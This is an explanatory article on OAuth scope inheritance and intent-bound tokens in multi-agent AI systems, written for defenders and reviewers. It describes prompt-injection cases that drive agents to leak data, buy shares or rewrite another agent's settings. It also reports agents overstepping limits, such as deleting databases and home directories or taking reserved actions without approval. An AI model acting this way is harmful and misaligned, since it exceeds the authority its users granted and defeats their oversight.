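# OAuth scope inheritance in multi-agent workflows and the binding of tokens to intent

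## How OAuth grants access, and what changes when agents hold the token

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. The program receives a token, a string that stands for a list of permissions called scopes, and presents it with each request for data or an action.

Companies now give such tokens to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which calls to make. Often an orchestrator agent divides a job among several sub-agents. Scope inheritance occurs when the hand-off gives a sub-agent scopes its task doesn't need. For example, a sub-agent that needs one scope may get a token that carries five. One proposed remedy is to bind the token to intent, so that the server receiving a call gets a record of the task along with the list of permissions and refuses calls that fall outside the task.

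### One grant, step by step

Before OAuth, a user who wanted a printing company to print photos from a photo-sharing site had to give the company their password for the site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The company had to store the password, typically as readable text. It could access far more of the account than it needed, for as long as it liked. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other company that used it. A break-in at any of these companies exposed everything the password protected.

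OAuth separates the parties. The user is the resource owner, and the printing company's program is the client. The resource server is the API that holds the photos. The authorization server is the service that the photo site trusts to log people in and issue tokens (one machine can do both of these last two jobs). When a person is present to approve the request, the client normally uses the authorization code grant:

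1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a request for particular scopes, say `photos:read`.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code.
4. The client proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token.
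5. The client presents the access token to the resource server, along with its request for the photos.
6. The resource server checks the token and returns the photos.

The user makes one decision, at step 2. Steps 5 and 6 can repeat hundreds of times on the strength of it.

The client may also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The new token can carry the same scopes or fewer, so OAuth has always let a client request less access than the user granted, though it does not require the client to do so.

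Many automated systems run without a user present and get tokens through a shorter flow, the client credentials grant. The program authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token for resources it controls or for access someone arranged beforehand.

### What the token contains

Hardt leaves the format of the token open. It can be a reference that the server looks up, or a self-contained statement with a signature that the server can verify. The usual format for the second is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Decoded, the printing company's token might look like this (the values are invented):

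```
{
  "iss": "https://login.photos.example",
  "sub": "user-381",
  "aud": "https://api.photos.example",
  "client_id": "print-shop",
  "iat": 1767225600,
  "exp": 1767226200,
  "jti": "9f2c-04",
  "scope": "photos:read"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer: the authorization server that produced the token |
| `sub` | The subject: here, the user who gave consent |
| `aud` | The audience: the API that should accept the token |
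| `client_id` | The program that obtained the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `jti` | A unique number, which helps a server notice a replayed token |
| `scope` | The permissions, with spaces between them |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, standardized these fields in 2021. The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires the issuer, expiry, audience and subject; Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) lists the other four beside them. The subject field should identify the user if one took part in the grant. With client credentials, no user takes part, so the field identifies the application.

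When the token arrives, the resource server verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. It then checks that the token names it as the audience, has not expired, and includes the scope that the operation requires. If every check passes, it serves the request. It can do all this without contacting the authorization server, so if the authorization server later withdraws access, the change may not take effect until the token expires. The token above lasts ten minutes, and Duende Software's sample token lasts an hour.

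No field in the token records why the client is making the call. Goswami (2025), who proposes an extended token for agents in *Agentic JWT*, notes that scopes also cannot express which agent invoked which. Neither gap mattered much when a single program with fixed code used each token.

### Bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it. Until the token expires, a thief who copies it from a log file has the same access as the rightful client, and so does an agent that finds the token in text it is processing.

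A sender-constrained token works only for a holder who proves possession of a particular key. The client generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server writes the public key, or a fingerprint of it, into a field of the token named `cnf`, for "confirmation". On each call, the client signs a statement with the private key, and the resource server checks the signature against the key in the token. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, is one standard for this. Its signed statement covers the method and address of the call, so someone who intercepts it cannot reuse it for a different method or address.

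This defends well against theft but does little about misuse by the rightful holder. Goswami objects to DPoP for that reason, since the request still represents a single party, regardless of why that party made it. Several agents may also run inside one process and share one client identity, and if the application keeps a single key for all of them, any of them can sign with it. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) therefore gives each agent its own key. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, and not a standard.

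### The assumption that agents break

In a conventional client, fixed code turns the user's request into an API call. A programmer decides in advance which photos a click on "print" fetches. Anyone with access to the code can read it, test it and expect the same behavior tomorrow. The resource server cannot confirm each request with the user, so it treats a valid request from the client as the user's own, which is usually accurate enough when the code is fixed.

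Goswami argues that this assumption is no longer close enough to true when a language model sits inside the client. The model receives a request, makes a plan, and picks the tools and their arguments at run time. The 2026 draft calls the result "intent-execution separation", meaning that what the agent does can diverge from what the user authorized while every token involved remains valid. Goswami has a stake in this diagnosis because he has applied for a patent on a remedy. The assumption is also more an inference from how OAuth works than a rule that Hardt lays down. OAuth never protected anyone from a dishonest or badly written client, but now even an honest, well-tested client can behave differently from one day to the next because of text that arrived in between.

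Attackers can supply that text. Prompt injection means writing input that makes a language model do something its operator or user did not intend. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's input overrides the model's standing instructions, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts the text in an email or document that the model later reads. The attack is possible because instructions and data both reach the model as text.

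One of Sotiropoulos's examples is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and include earlier attachments. Later, the user asks for a summary of the thread. The agent reads the hidden instruction, gathers the messages and attachments, and sends them out without the user clicking on anything. Copilot leaked the data with the victim's own permissions, so a resource server making the checks described above would have had no reason to refuse. The token would have been genuine, with the right audience and scopes that covered both reading and sending.

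The same gap can exist without an attacker. Sotiropoulos also cites a case in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and ran a command that deleted a production database.

A person watching each step might have caught either case. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems without any single person approving each one. Short-lived tokens help less than one might hope, because agents are fast. According to Goswami, they make thousands of API calls an hour. At 3,000 an hour, an agent can make 250 calls before a five-minute token expires.

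### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to use its own authority for a party who lacks it. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988, from the case of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told the compiler to put its debugging output in a file in that directory. The file held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. This was possible because the compiler had permission to write to the file, even though the user didn't, and had no way to check whose authority it was using.

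Multi-agent workflows reproduce this arrangement by design. A specialist agent acts on requests from other agents, some of which have far less authority than it does, and the requests are usually in natural language that no resource server sees. Goswami's draft describes a low-privilege classifier agent that tricks a high-privilege patcher agent into modifying critical system files. The patcher presents its own token. If the token is sender-constrained, the patcher signs with its own key and the signature is valid, so DPoP does not prevent the attack.

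### A patching system with four agents

The classifier and the patcher are part of a system that Goswami built as a test bed. The system monitors a GitHub repository. When someone pushes a change, it finds the files that list the project's dependencies (such as `pom.xml` or `package.json`) and looks up known flaws in those packages at osv.dev, a public vulnerability database. It then ranks the flaws, writes patches, opens pull requests (proposals to change the code), and merges them into the project.

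Five scopes cover this access: `vuln:read` to query the vulnerability database, `repo:read` and `repo:write` to read and change files, `pr:create` to open a pull request, and `pr:merge` to merge it. The agents and their calls come from Goswami's paper, but the scope names and their assignment in the table are illustrative.

| Agent | What it does | APIs it calls | Scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Decides what happens next and uses the other agents as tools | None | Holds all five, to delegate |
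| Planner | Reads dependency files, fetches vulnerabilities, plans the patches | GitHub, osv.dev | Needs `vuln:read`, `repo:read` |
| Classifier | Works out which package ecosystem the files belong to | osv.dev | Needs `vuln:read` |
| Patcher | Writes the patch, opens the pull request, merges it | GitHub | Needs `repo:read`, `repo:write`, `pr:create`, `pr:merge` |

The supervisor makes no API calls, so it needs no scopes for its own work, but it holds more scopes than any other agent because it has to hand them out.

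The easiest design is for the supervisor to pass its own token to the other three agents. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes the same shortcut between a user and an agent, where the agent receives the user's token, and calls it impersonation. Whoever compromises the agent gains everything the token allows. In the patching system, the planner, classifier and patcher would each hold five permissions, for a total of fifteen, when their tasks require only seven. The patcher would have one too many and the planner three.

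The classifier has four scopes it doesn't need, and these are the main concern. It handles text from dependency files, some of it possibly written by outside contributors. A comment planted in a `pom.xml` file could contain an instruction to merge the contributor's own pull request. If any of the classifier's tools can reach GitHub, the inherited token will authorize the merge.

O'Reilly's *Who authorized that* attributes the problem to most organizations treating a hand-off between agents as orchestration, or getting work to the right place, when it is also a grant of authority. Using the application's own identity encourages this. Goswami's baseline version of the system uses the client credentials grant, under which the token represents the application as a whole, so GitHub cannot tell the classifier from the patcher by their token. The token also doesn't name a user, and since a code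 push starts the job, there may be no fresh request from a person to compare it with. The only human intent involved is that of whoever set the system up.

Giving each agent exactly the scopes in the table would remove the eight surplus permissions. One way to do this is token exchange, an OAuth extension for swapping one token for another. But the patcher would still legitimately hold `repo:write`, which would let it rewrite the login code as well as update one vulnerable library. Goswami compares a scope to admission to a building, which lets a visitor in whether they have come for a meeting or to renovate the fifth floor.

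Goswami thinks it is impractical to keep dividing scopes more finely, because a model can combine calls in more ways than anyone could define scopes for, and because developers fall back on one coarse set for the whole application. That seems right about the patcher but too pessimistic about the classifier, which a single well-chosen scope would keep out of GitHub. The case for intent binding is strongest where the scopes are already as narrow as the task permits and the agent can still use them to do the wrong thing.

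A server that checks intent can refuse a bad call, but the agent may still try to make it. The first version of Goswami's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a draft posted to the IETF, lists model non-determinism and LLM safety as out of scope.

### Identity and Privilege Abuse in the OWASP list

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community known for ranking software security risks, named this problem Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) and listed it third in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) highlights this threat and two others, and credits more than 100 researchers and practitioners with input. The list carries weight as considered expert opinion about what matters, but it doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

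John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, presented the release-candidate wording in January 2026. It describes how weak scoping and dynamic delegation let agents gain privileges or impersonate one another through "cached credentials, inherited roles, or unintended delegated scopes". Sotiropoulos explains that agents reuse credentials left in their context, memory or tool output, including credentials that nobody meant to forward.

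In the example, a coding assistant holds a high-privilege GitHub token for managing repository settings. During a hand-off, the token leaks to an orchestration agent that should have had few privileges. An attacker then sends the orchestration agent a crafted request, and the agent makes a private repository public or deletes it. Sotiropoulos calls this agent a confused deputy, which stretches Hardy's term a little, because Hardy's compiler was supposed to have its authority and this agent got its authority by accident. Keeping authority with its intended holder would therefore have stopped this attack, but it would not have protected the billing file in Hardy's case.

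Sotiropoulos recommends "workflow-bound tokens and continuous authorisation", and signed goals as a defense against manipulated input. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the item, recommends more specific controls: "signed intent envelopes" that block a token when it is stale or out of context, short-lived credentials limited to one task, and a fresh authorization for each action.

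*OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk in Agentic AI*, a post by The Nexus Guard, discusses transitive permissions, which an agent can exercise only through other agents or their tokens. In the patching system, a classifier with only `vuln:read` effectively has `pr:merge` if it can get the patcher to merge. According to the post, OWASP advises organizations to detect "transitive privilege inheritance", revoke stale entitlements and require re-authorization when an agent's privileges rise. PointGuard AI and The Nexus Guard both promote products for agent identity, and the wording on these two points is theirs, not OWASP's. Neither summary specifies what a signed intent should contain, who should sign it, or which server should refuse the call.

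## Find the ways a low-privilege agent gains higher scopes

A reviewer can inspect a multi-agent workflow by listing the scopes each agent's task needs and the scopes the agent can use. The second list takes more work because an agent can often use a scope that no configuration file assigns to it.

A low-privilege agent can gain higher scopes in five main ways. The orchestrator may pass on its own token. Agents in one process may share credentials. A session may accumulate scopes as the user approves one request after another. A token may outlast the task that required it. In these four cases, the low-privilege agent holds a surplus token or has the means to get one. Finally, the agent may get a more privileged agent to act for it, without holding anything extra itself.

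An agent that holds surplus scopes needs a different remedy from one that influences a more privileged agent. If the classifier in the patching system loses its surplus scopes, GitHub will refuse its attempt to merge a pull request. But the classifier could still get the patcher to merge it. Preventing that requires limiting what the classifier can ask the patcher to do, or checking the request against the task.

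An inspector therefore needs the two graphs that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates: a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. Problems of possession show up on the delegation graph and problems of influence on the provenance graph. GitHub belongs on both because it carries out the agents' calls and supplies the agents with text that outsiders wrote.

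### Counting the excess

When all three workers inherit the supervisor's token, they hold 15 agent-scope pairs, 8 more than their tasks need. The table shows where the excess is.

| Agent | `vuln:read` | `repo:read` | `repo:write` | `pr:create` | `pr:merge` | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | needed | needed | excess | excess | excess | 3 |
| Classifier | needed | excess | excess | excess | excess | 4 |
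| Patcher | excess | needed | needed | needed | needed | 1 |

Six of the eight excess pairs would let an agent change the repository. The other two, the classifier's `repo:read` and the patcher's `vuln:read`, grant only read access, and the patcher's hardly matters because the vulnerability database is public. The count helps in deciding where to look first and checking that a fix worked, but it doesn't measure risk.

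Filling in the "needed" cells takes judgment. A month of logs will show which scopes each agent used. But an agent with surplus scopes may have used some it should never have had, and a rare but legitimate job may not have come up that month, so the logs need checking against a description of each agent's work.

### The orchestrator passes on its own token

The supervisor may share its token because that is the easiest design, but OAuth also leaves it with few options. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different token format, points out that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's scopes, and it does so when it issues the token. The supervisor can't remove `pr:merge` from a signed token because any edit would invalidate the signature. It has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token or pass on the one it has. The O'Reilly article adds a third possibility, that the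 sub-agent gets no token and its part of the work goes untracked. The article's writer is developing AIP, and so has an interest in the diagnosis.

GitHub accepts the classifier's calls because nothing in the token shows that the classifier was meant to have less access. Even a token that listed every hand-off might not help much, because resource servers have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes from one hop to the next. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a server therefore can't mechanically reject a hand-off that widens the scopes. If one service uses the scope `repo:write` and another uses `contents:edit`, a program can't tell from the names which is broader.

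*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a laboratory test that shows how a careful system can still miss the problem. The test used a medical reimbursement workflow built on Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that independently built agents use to exchange messages and tasks. A client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent handled a claim with synthetic data. Each request carried its immediate sender's signature and a separate record of the authority behind the request, including the path that authority had taken.

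The researchers tried 15 attacks, and the system rejected 14. In the one that succeeded, they added permission to approve reimbursements to the scopes that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent. The path check confirmed that the right parties appeared in the right order and that the request had reached the right destination. It did not check whether each hop's scopes were a subset of the previous hop's, or in symbols, whether

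Scope<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ Scope<sub>i</sub>.

Donno and colleagues tested the path check in isolation. In a live request, an outsider could not have made the same change without the key that protected the record. Still, the result suggests that a complete delegation record does not prove that authority narrowed along the way, so the scopes at each hop also need to be compared.

When an orchestrator shares its token, calls from different agents carry the same token ID (`jti`). To detect this, an inspector needs both a resource server log that records the ID and an orchestrator log that shows which agent was working at the time, because either log alone looks normal.

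None of the incidents and demonstrations in this section shows a broad OAuth token passing from one agent to a less privileged one in a live system. The OWASP case of the leaked GitHub token is an illustration. The closest real incident involved file access. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full file-system access, which the user's request had never authorized. No attacker was involved, but the sub-agent had far more access than its job required.

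Xu and colleagues also wrote 600 ordinary office tasks to measure how often agents act without the required approval. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves other actions for explicit approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it, with tools for both available. No one tried to trick the agents. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervisors divided the work among sub-agents, the figure averaged 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three.

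The deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more hand-offs, so depth alone may not explain the increase. Networks of peers with no supervisor took reserved actions in only 0.7% of tasks, but they also finished fewer tasks (86.1%, against 97.1% for the hierarchies). The hierarchies probably take more reserved actions because each supervisor restates the task for the level below and conveys the goal more reliably than the restriction.

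Inspectors will hear the excuse that the classifier has `pr:merge` but its instructions forbid merging. The agents in these tests were in the same position, with working tools for the reserved actions and only an instruction against using them. Testing the lead model alone gives little reassurance either. Teams with a strong lead agent and weaker sub-agents took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for teams made up entirely of the strong model. The benchmark did not use OAuth tokens, so it measures how often agents misuse a permission they already have, not how permissions spread.

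### Agents in one process share credentials

Agents in one process usually share the application's single registration with the authorization server, and any of them may be able to read the client secret or call the function that uses it. An agent with that access can request higher scopes itself, without another agent passing it a token. In the patching system, the supervisor could give the classifier a token with only `vuln:read`, but the classifier could still request one with `pr:merge` because the application's registration allows all five scopes.

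An inspector who looks only at the tokens in use will miss this. The registration at the authorization server shows every scope that any agent in the process can request. In the patching system, each worker can request five, which brings the excess count back to eight. The authorization server won't refuse the request, because it authenticates the application, which is entitled to the scope.

The traces are poor because only the application can distinguish the agents, and only if it records which one made each call. A simple test is to pick a call from GitHub's log and try to name the agent that made it. If no one can, no one can show that the classifier has stayed within its limits.

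Shared keys can also undermine the records meant to constrain agents. In the reimbursement system, Donno and colleagues protected the record of authority with an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key. Every component that had to create or check the record held the same key. This keeps outsiders from altering the record, but any component that can check the code can also forge a record with a valid code.

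The researchers then let the hospital's agent misbehave. It raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code, and signed the new request with its own legitimate key. The request passed the checks on the sender, the authority and the path. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a low-privilege agent gaining authority through a shared credential, although the agent raised a spending limit rather than adding scopes. The test ran in a prototype on one computer, and the experimenters gave the agent the key on purpose, as many real applications do for convenience.

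### A session collects scopes through repeated consent

In step-up authorization, a client starts with few scopes and asks for more as it needs them. This should be better than asking for everything at the start, but in the usual implementation the session's access only grows.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data, sets out the procedure:

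1. The client calls a tool, and the server refuses because the token lacks a scope. The refusal names the scope.
2. The client combines the scopes it requested earlier with the one the server now demands.
3. It requests authorization for the combined set, which may mean asking the user again.
4. It retries the call with the new token.

Step 2 of the specification keeps the client's old scopes so that the client doesn't get stuck switching between tokens. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that replaced its old scopes with the new one. It held `employees:read` and tried to update a record, which required `employees:write`. The client got a token with only `employees:write`, so its next read failed. It then swapped back to `employees:read`, the next update failed, and the loop continued indefinitely.

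The July 28, 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives clients the same advice, and the Agentic AI Foundation presents it as support for long-running agent work. But the procedure has no step in which the client gives up a scope it has finished using.

Suppose a developer runs the patching system by hand, and all its agents reach GitHub through one MCP client. The planner needs to read the dependency files, so the developer approves `repo:read`. The patcher then needs to change a file, open a pull request and merge it, so the developer approves `repo:write`, `pr:create` and `pr:merge` in turn. Each request is reasonable when it appears. But when the planner reads the next dependency file, it uses a token that can merge code, even though the developer was never asked to give the planner that permission.

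TianPan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Acquired Across Chained Tool Calls* gives a larger hypothetical example, in which an agent makes eleven tool calls, goes through three step-ups and ends up with the combined scopes of every tool it touched. Under MCP, the session would hold several tokens that gain scopes separately, because each token is valid for only one server and servers must reject tokens meant for others. An agent with access to the whole session could still use them all. TianPan.co also describes the common alternative, in which the framework adds up the scopes of every installed tool and requests them on one screen before work begins. This is worse because the session starts with every scope that step-up could have added. MCP clients can come close to this by accident, because a client requests every scope on a server's published list if the server doesn't specify which scopes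 a call needs. Under the specification, that list is supposed to be minimal, but whoever sets up the server has to keep it that way.

The user approved every scope, so the server doesn't refuse these calls. If the application runs without a user, the client may still attempt a step-up, and only the authorization server's policy can stop it.

This path leaves the clearest trace of the five. The authorization server's records show a series of tokens for the same client and user, each with a longer list of scopes than the last, and the API's log shows a refusal just before each new token. An investigator can measure the excess by comparing the scopes in the latest token with those the session used in the past hour.

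### Scope can widen with no one asking

A session can also gain access because of an ordinary software fault. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that multi-agent systems fail to keep track of authority in normal operation, even if no one can trick their models. Most of the paper is conceptual, but it reports three faults from a business AI platform in production. The platform's engineers found and fixed them while stabilizing the system, and none involved an attacker.

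The platform divided users' work into workspaces, and a gateway was supposed to tie each session to one of them. When this failed, the gateway silently fell back to a global login. The user stayed logged in without being confined to the workspace, and later requests reached resources outside it.

The second fault was in the API for entering a workspace, which returned the standard success code even when the connection had failed. Users believed they were working in isolation when they weren't, and the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken effect.

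The third fault was that the platform checked each agent's credentials but not the origin of its container, the packaged program in which the agent ran. Someone could therefore have built a container from unverified software and still presented valid credentials.

The gateway fault is good evidence that scope can widen silently without an attack, but it is not evidence of scope inheritance between agents, because a user's session widened and no token passed from one agent to another. The false success code may be the same failure seen from a different part of the system. The container fault is weaker evidence than Tallam suggests. Tallam concludes that in all three cases someone operated with broader authority than intended, but the missing check on containers only made this possible, and the paper describes no one who took advantage of it. Tallam also does not count the affected sessions,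 and acknowledges that three cases from one system do not prove the general model.

An inspector can test for these faults by deliberately making the step that narrows access fail, then checking whether the next request fails too. In the patching system, that would mean blocking the request for the classifier's narrow token and watching whether the supervisor stops or sends its own token instead. Reading the success codes in the log would not have exposed the fault on Tallam's platform, because the codes were wrong.

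### A token outlasts its task

A token expires at a set time, whether or not the task is finished. If the patcher finishes in four minutes and its token lasts an hour, the token stays valid for another 56 minutes. At the earlier rate of 3,000 calls an hour, any agent that finds the token in a cache or a log could make up to 2,800 more calls in that time. A refresh token can extend the exposure further.

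Tallam summarizes a proof by Parakhin (2026) that when tokens expire after a set time, the number of unauthorized operations grows in proportion to *v* × TTL, where *v* is the agent's rate of operations and TTL (time to live) is the token's lifetime. Parakhin instead proposes limiting how many operations an agent can carry out before its authority must be checked again, which caps unauthorized operations at a fixed number however fast the agent works.

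Short token lifetimes conflict with long tasks. An agent working overnight can't ask a sleeping user to log in every ten minutes. The July 2026 MCP release explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation connects to long-running workflows. A refresh token may be the right choice for such a job, but someone has to make sure it stops working when the job ends.

The API will accept a leftover token because it has no record of whether the task is over. An inspector can look for a token issued before the present task began, calls that continue after the task ended, or a refresh when no task is open. OAuth logs contain only the token times, so the orchestrator has to record when each task starts and stops, and the inspector has to compare the two records.

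The best-documented harm from long-lived tokens is the theft from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from these accounts between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20. Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

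Salesloft later said that the attacker had entered Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens there. CyberScoop reported at the time that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were stored in that environment. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The limits on those tokens worked, since only accounts connected to Drift were exposed.

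An outsider stole the tokens. No low-privilege agent inherited anything, and the same theft could have happened to an integration with no AI in it. The tokens were not left over from a finished task either, because Drift needed continuing access to do its job. The case shows how much damage an unauthorized party can do after reaching a store of long-lived tokens, and an agent that can read such a store has the same access as the thief.

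It also shows how permission to read can lead to broader access. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, all of which can appear in customers' support cases. A scope that looks harmless, like the classifier's surplus `repo:read`, is much more dangerous if someone once left a password in the repository. The excess count doesn't measure this risk, so an inspector should also search for credentials in the data that each low-privilege agent can read.

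The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Because the Drift connection had a separate identity in Salesforce, affected companies could still search the logs for unusual activity from it and find out what had been taken. If agents shared an identity, it would be harder to tell which one had done what.

### A weak agent gets a stronger one to act

Suppose the problems described so far are fixed, so each worker in the patching system has a separate identity and a short-lived token with exactly the scopes it needs, and the excess count is zero. If each worker can steer the others, all eight excess pairs return as transitive permissions. For example, the planner can get the patcher to write files, and the patcher can get another worker to query the vulnerability database.

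Eight is the worst case. The supervisor uses the workers as tools and they don't call each other directly, so text from the classifier reaches the patcher only if the supervisor passes it on. To find the actual number, one can start with each agent that reads text from outsiders and follow its output through the provenance graph. Wherever that output can affect what another agent does, the other agent's scopes count toward what the first can bring about.

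The API's log can't expose this escalation, because it records only an authorized agent making a call within its scopes. Only the messages between agents show what happened, if anyone kept them. Three demonstrations from 2025 show how this works, and they differ in who held the authority.

#### ServiceNow's agent teams

Now Assist is a set of AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. AppOmni, a security company, showed that a low-privilege user could exploit these agents to read a confidential ticket. The user could create tickets but not read other people's. An administrator had two agents available, one that categorized tickets and one that could read, create and change records.

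The low-privilege user planted instructions in a ticket. When the administrator asked for help with that ticket, the categorizing agent followed the instructions and enlisted the record-keeping agent. The agents copied text from the confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

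The agents did not exchange any tokens. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so both were already acting with the administrator's authority. The categorizing agent was weaker only because it had fewer tools. The case therefore combines shared authority and influence. A narrower token for the categorizing agent would not have been enough, since the record-keeping agent could do the reading and writing itself.

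ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who did the research, told The Hacker News (2025) that this made the discovery alarming. Three defaults made the attack possible: the language model supported agents finding each other, ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and it made them discoverable when an administrator published them. AppOmni, which describes these settings, sells a product that monitors such agents, but anyone inspecting a Now Assist installation can check the settings without it. They should also check whether powerful tools require a person's approval, because the attack worked only when the tools ran without it.

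#### The unauthorized stock purchase

Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a similar problem between agents that communicate through A2A. A financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and buy shares asked a malicious research assistant, run by someone else, for news about the AI market. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent further instructions in the same conversation, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. In another test, the research assistant extracted the user's chat history and a description of the financial assistant's tools.

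The research assistant never had permission to trade. The financial assistant bought the shares with its own tool, on behalf of its own user. Okta, which sells identity software, wrongly says in its summary that the research assistant "inherited access" to the trading tool. Okta uses the case to argue for tokens that narrow at each hand-off, so that a research assistant's attempt to buy shares would fail. Even a perfectly narrowed token would not have stopped this trade, because the research assistant never tried to buy shares. Okta also suggests having a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the agents can't reach, which would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase.

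The financial assistant's activity log showed four additional actions, including the purchase, between the request for news and the reply. A user of a normal chat interface would have seen only the news summary. This was a demonstration, and Unit 42 had not observed the technique in a real attack. It found no flaw in A2A itself, and it considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The patching system meets that condition as long as no one connects it to an outside agent.

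#### Coding agents that change each other's settings

An agent can also influence another without sending it a message. Many developers use more than one coding agent on the same project. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could cause one coding agent, GitHub Copilot, to change the configuration of another, Claude Code. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* explains that when the developer next used Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran the attacker's program. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

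Copilot began with only permission to write files, which a coding agent needs, and received no OAuth token from Claude Code. Willison (2025) observed that sensibly designed agents already blocked changes to their own settings, but that this protection fails when a second agent on the same machine can make those changes. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

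The trace is a changed settings file, which may be easy to overlook. Some of these files are in the developer's home directory rather than the project, so a colleague reviewing the project's changes would never see them. An inspector has to compare the settings of every agent on the machine before and after a run. The change may also take effect days later, in a session where nobody planted anything.

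This case also shows that influence can lead to possession, so the two can't be checked once and then treated separately. Copilot started with influence over another agent's settings. Once the attacker's program is running under the developer's account, it can probably read any tokens that the account can read, and the attacker no longer needs to influence an agent.

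## Narrow the scope each time one agent delegates to another

When the supervisor shares its token, the classifier receives five scopes but needs only one. The remedy is attenuation, which means that each hand-off gives the recipient only authority that the giver holds and the recipient's job requires. Surapani and colleagues found several recent proposals converging on this approach, though they regard it as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. OAuth can narrow scopes through the authorization server, and some newer token formats let agents narrow their own tokens. Both methods require a system that can already tell its agents apart.

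### Give each agent its own identity

The authorization server can't tell apart agents that share a registration, so each agent needs its own registration or key, stored where other agents in the same process can't read it. The O'Reilly article puts identity ahead of attenuation and calls for a credential that the receiving system can verify independently. A hostname or an API key isn't enough, because another program can fake a hostname or copy a key.

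Microsoft recommends giving every agent a stable identity with a named owner and a written purpose, and making its privileges temporary. That suits the patching system, which has four permanent agents. An orchestrator that starts dozens of helpers for one job may need something lighter. Under *AIP*, it can generate a key pair for each helper and use the public key as the helper's identity, with a token that expires in minutes.

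The agent's identity should also be separate from the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents often act indistinguishably from users, which leaves no way to hold either accountable. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) goes further and requires every agent to act under a delegation from a user. The patching system doesn't meet that requirement because a code push starts the job. To comply, the system's owner would have to authorize the supervisor in advance and appear in the tokens as the user.

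### The intersection rule

The basic rule for a hand-off is

S(child) = S(parent) ∩ S(role).

S(parent) is the set of scopes the delegating agent holds, and S(role) is the set an administrator has listed for the recipient's job. The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both. For the classifier, the calculation is

{`vuln:read`, `repo:read`, `repo:write`, `pr:create`, `pr:merge`} ∩ {`vuln:read`} = {`vuln:read`}.

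By the same rule, the planner gets two scopes and the patcher gets four. The workers now hold only the seven scopes they need, so the excess count falls to zero.

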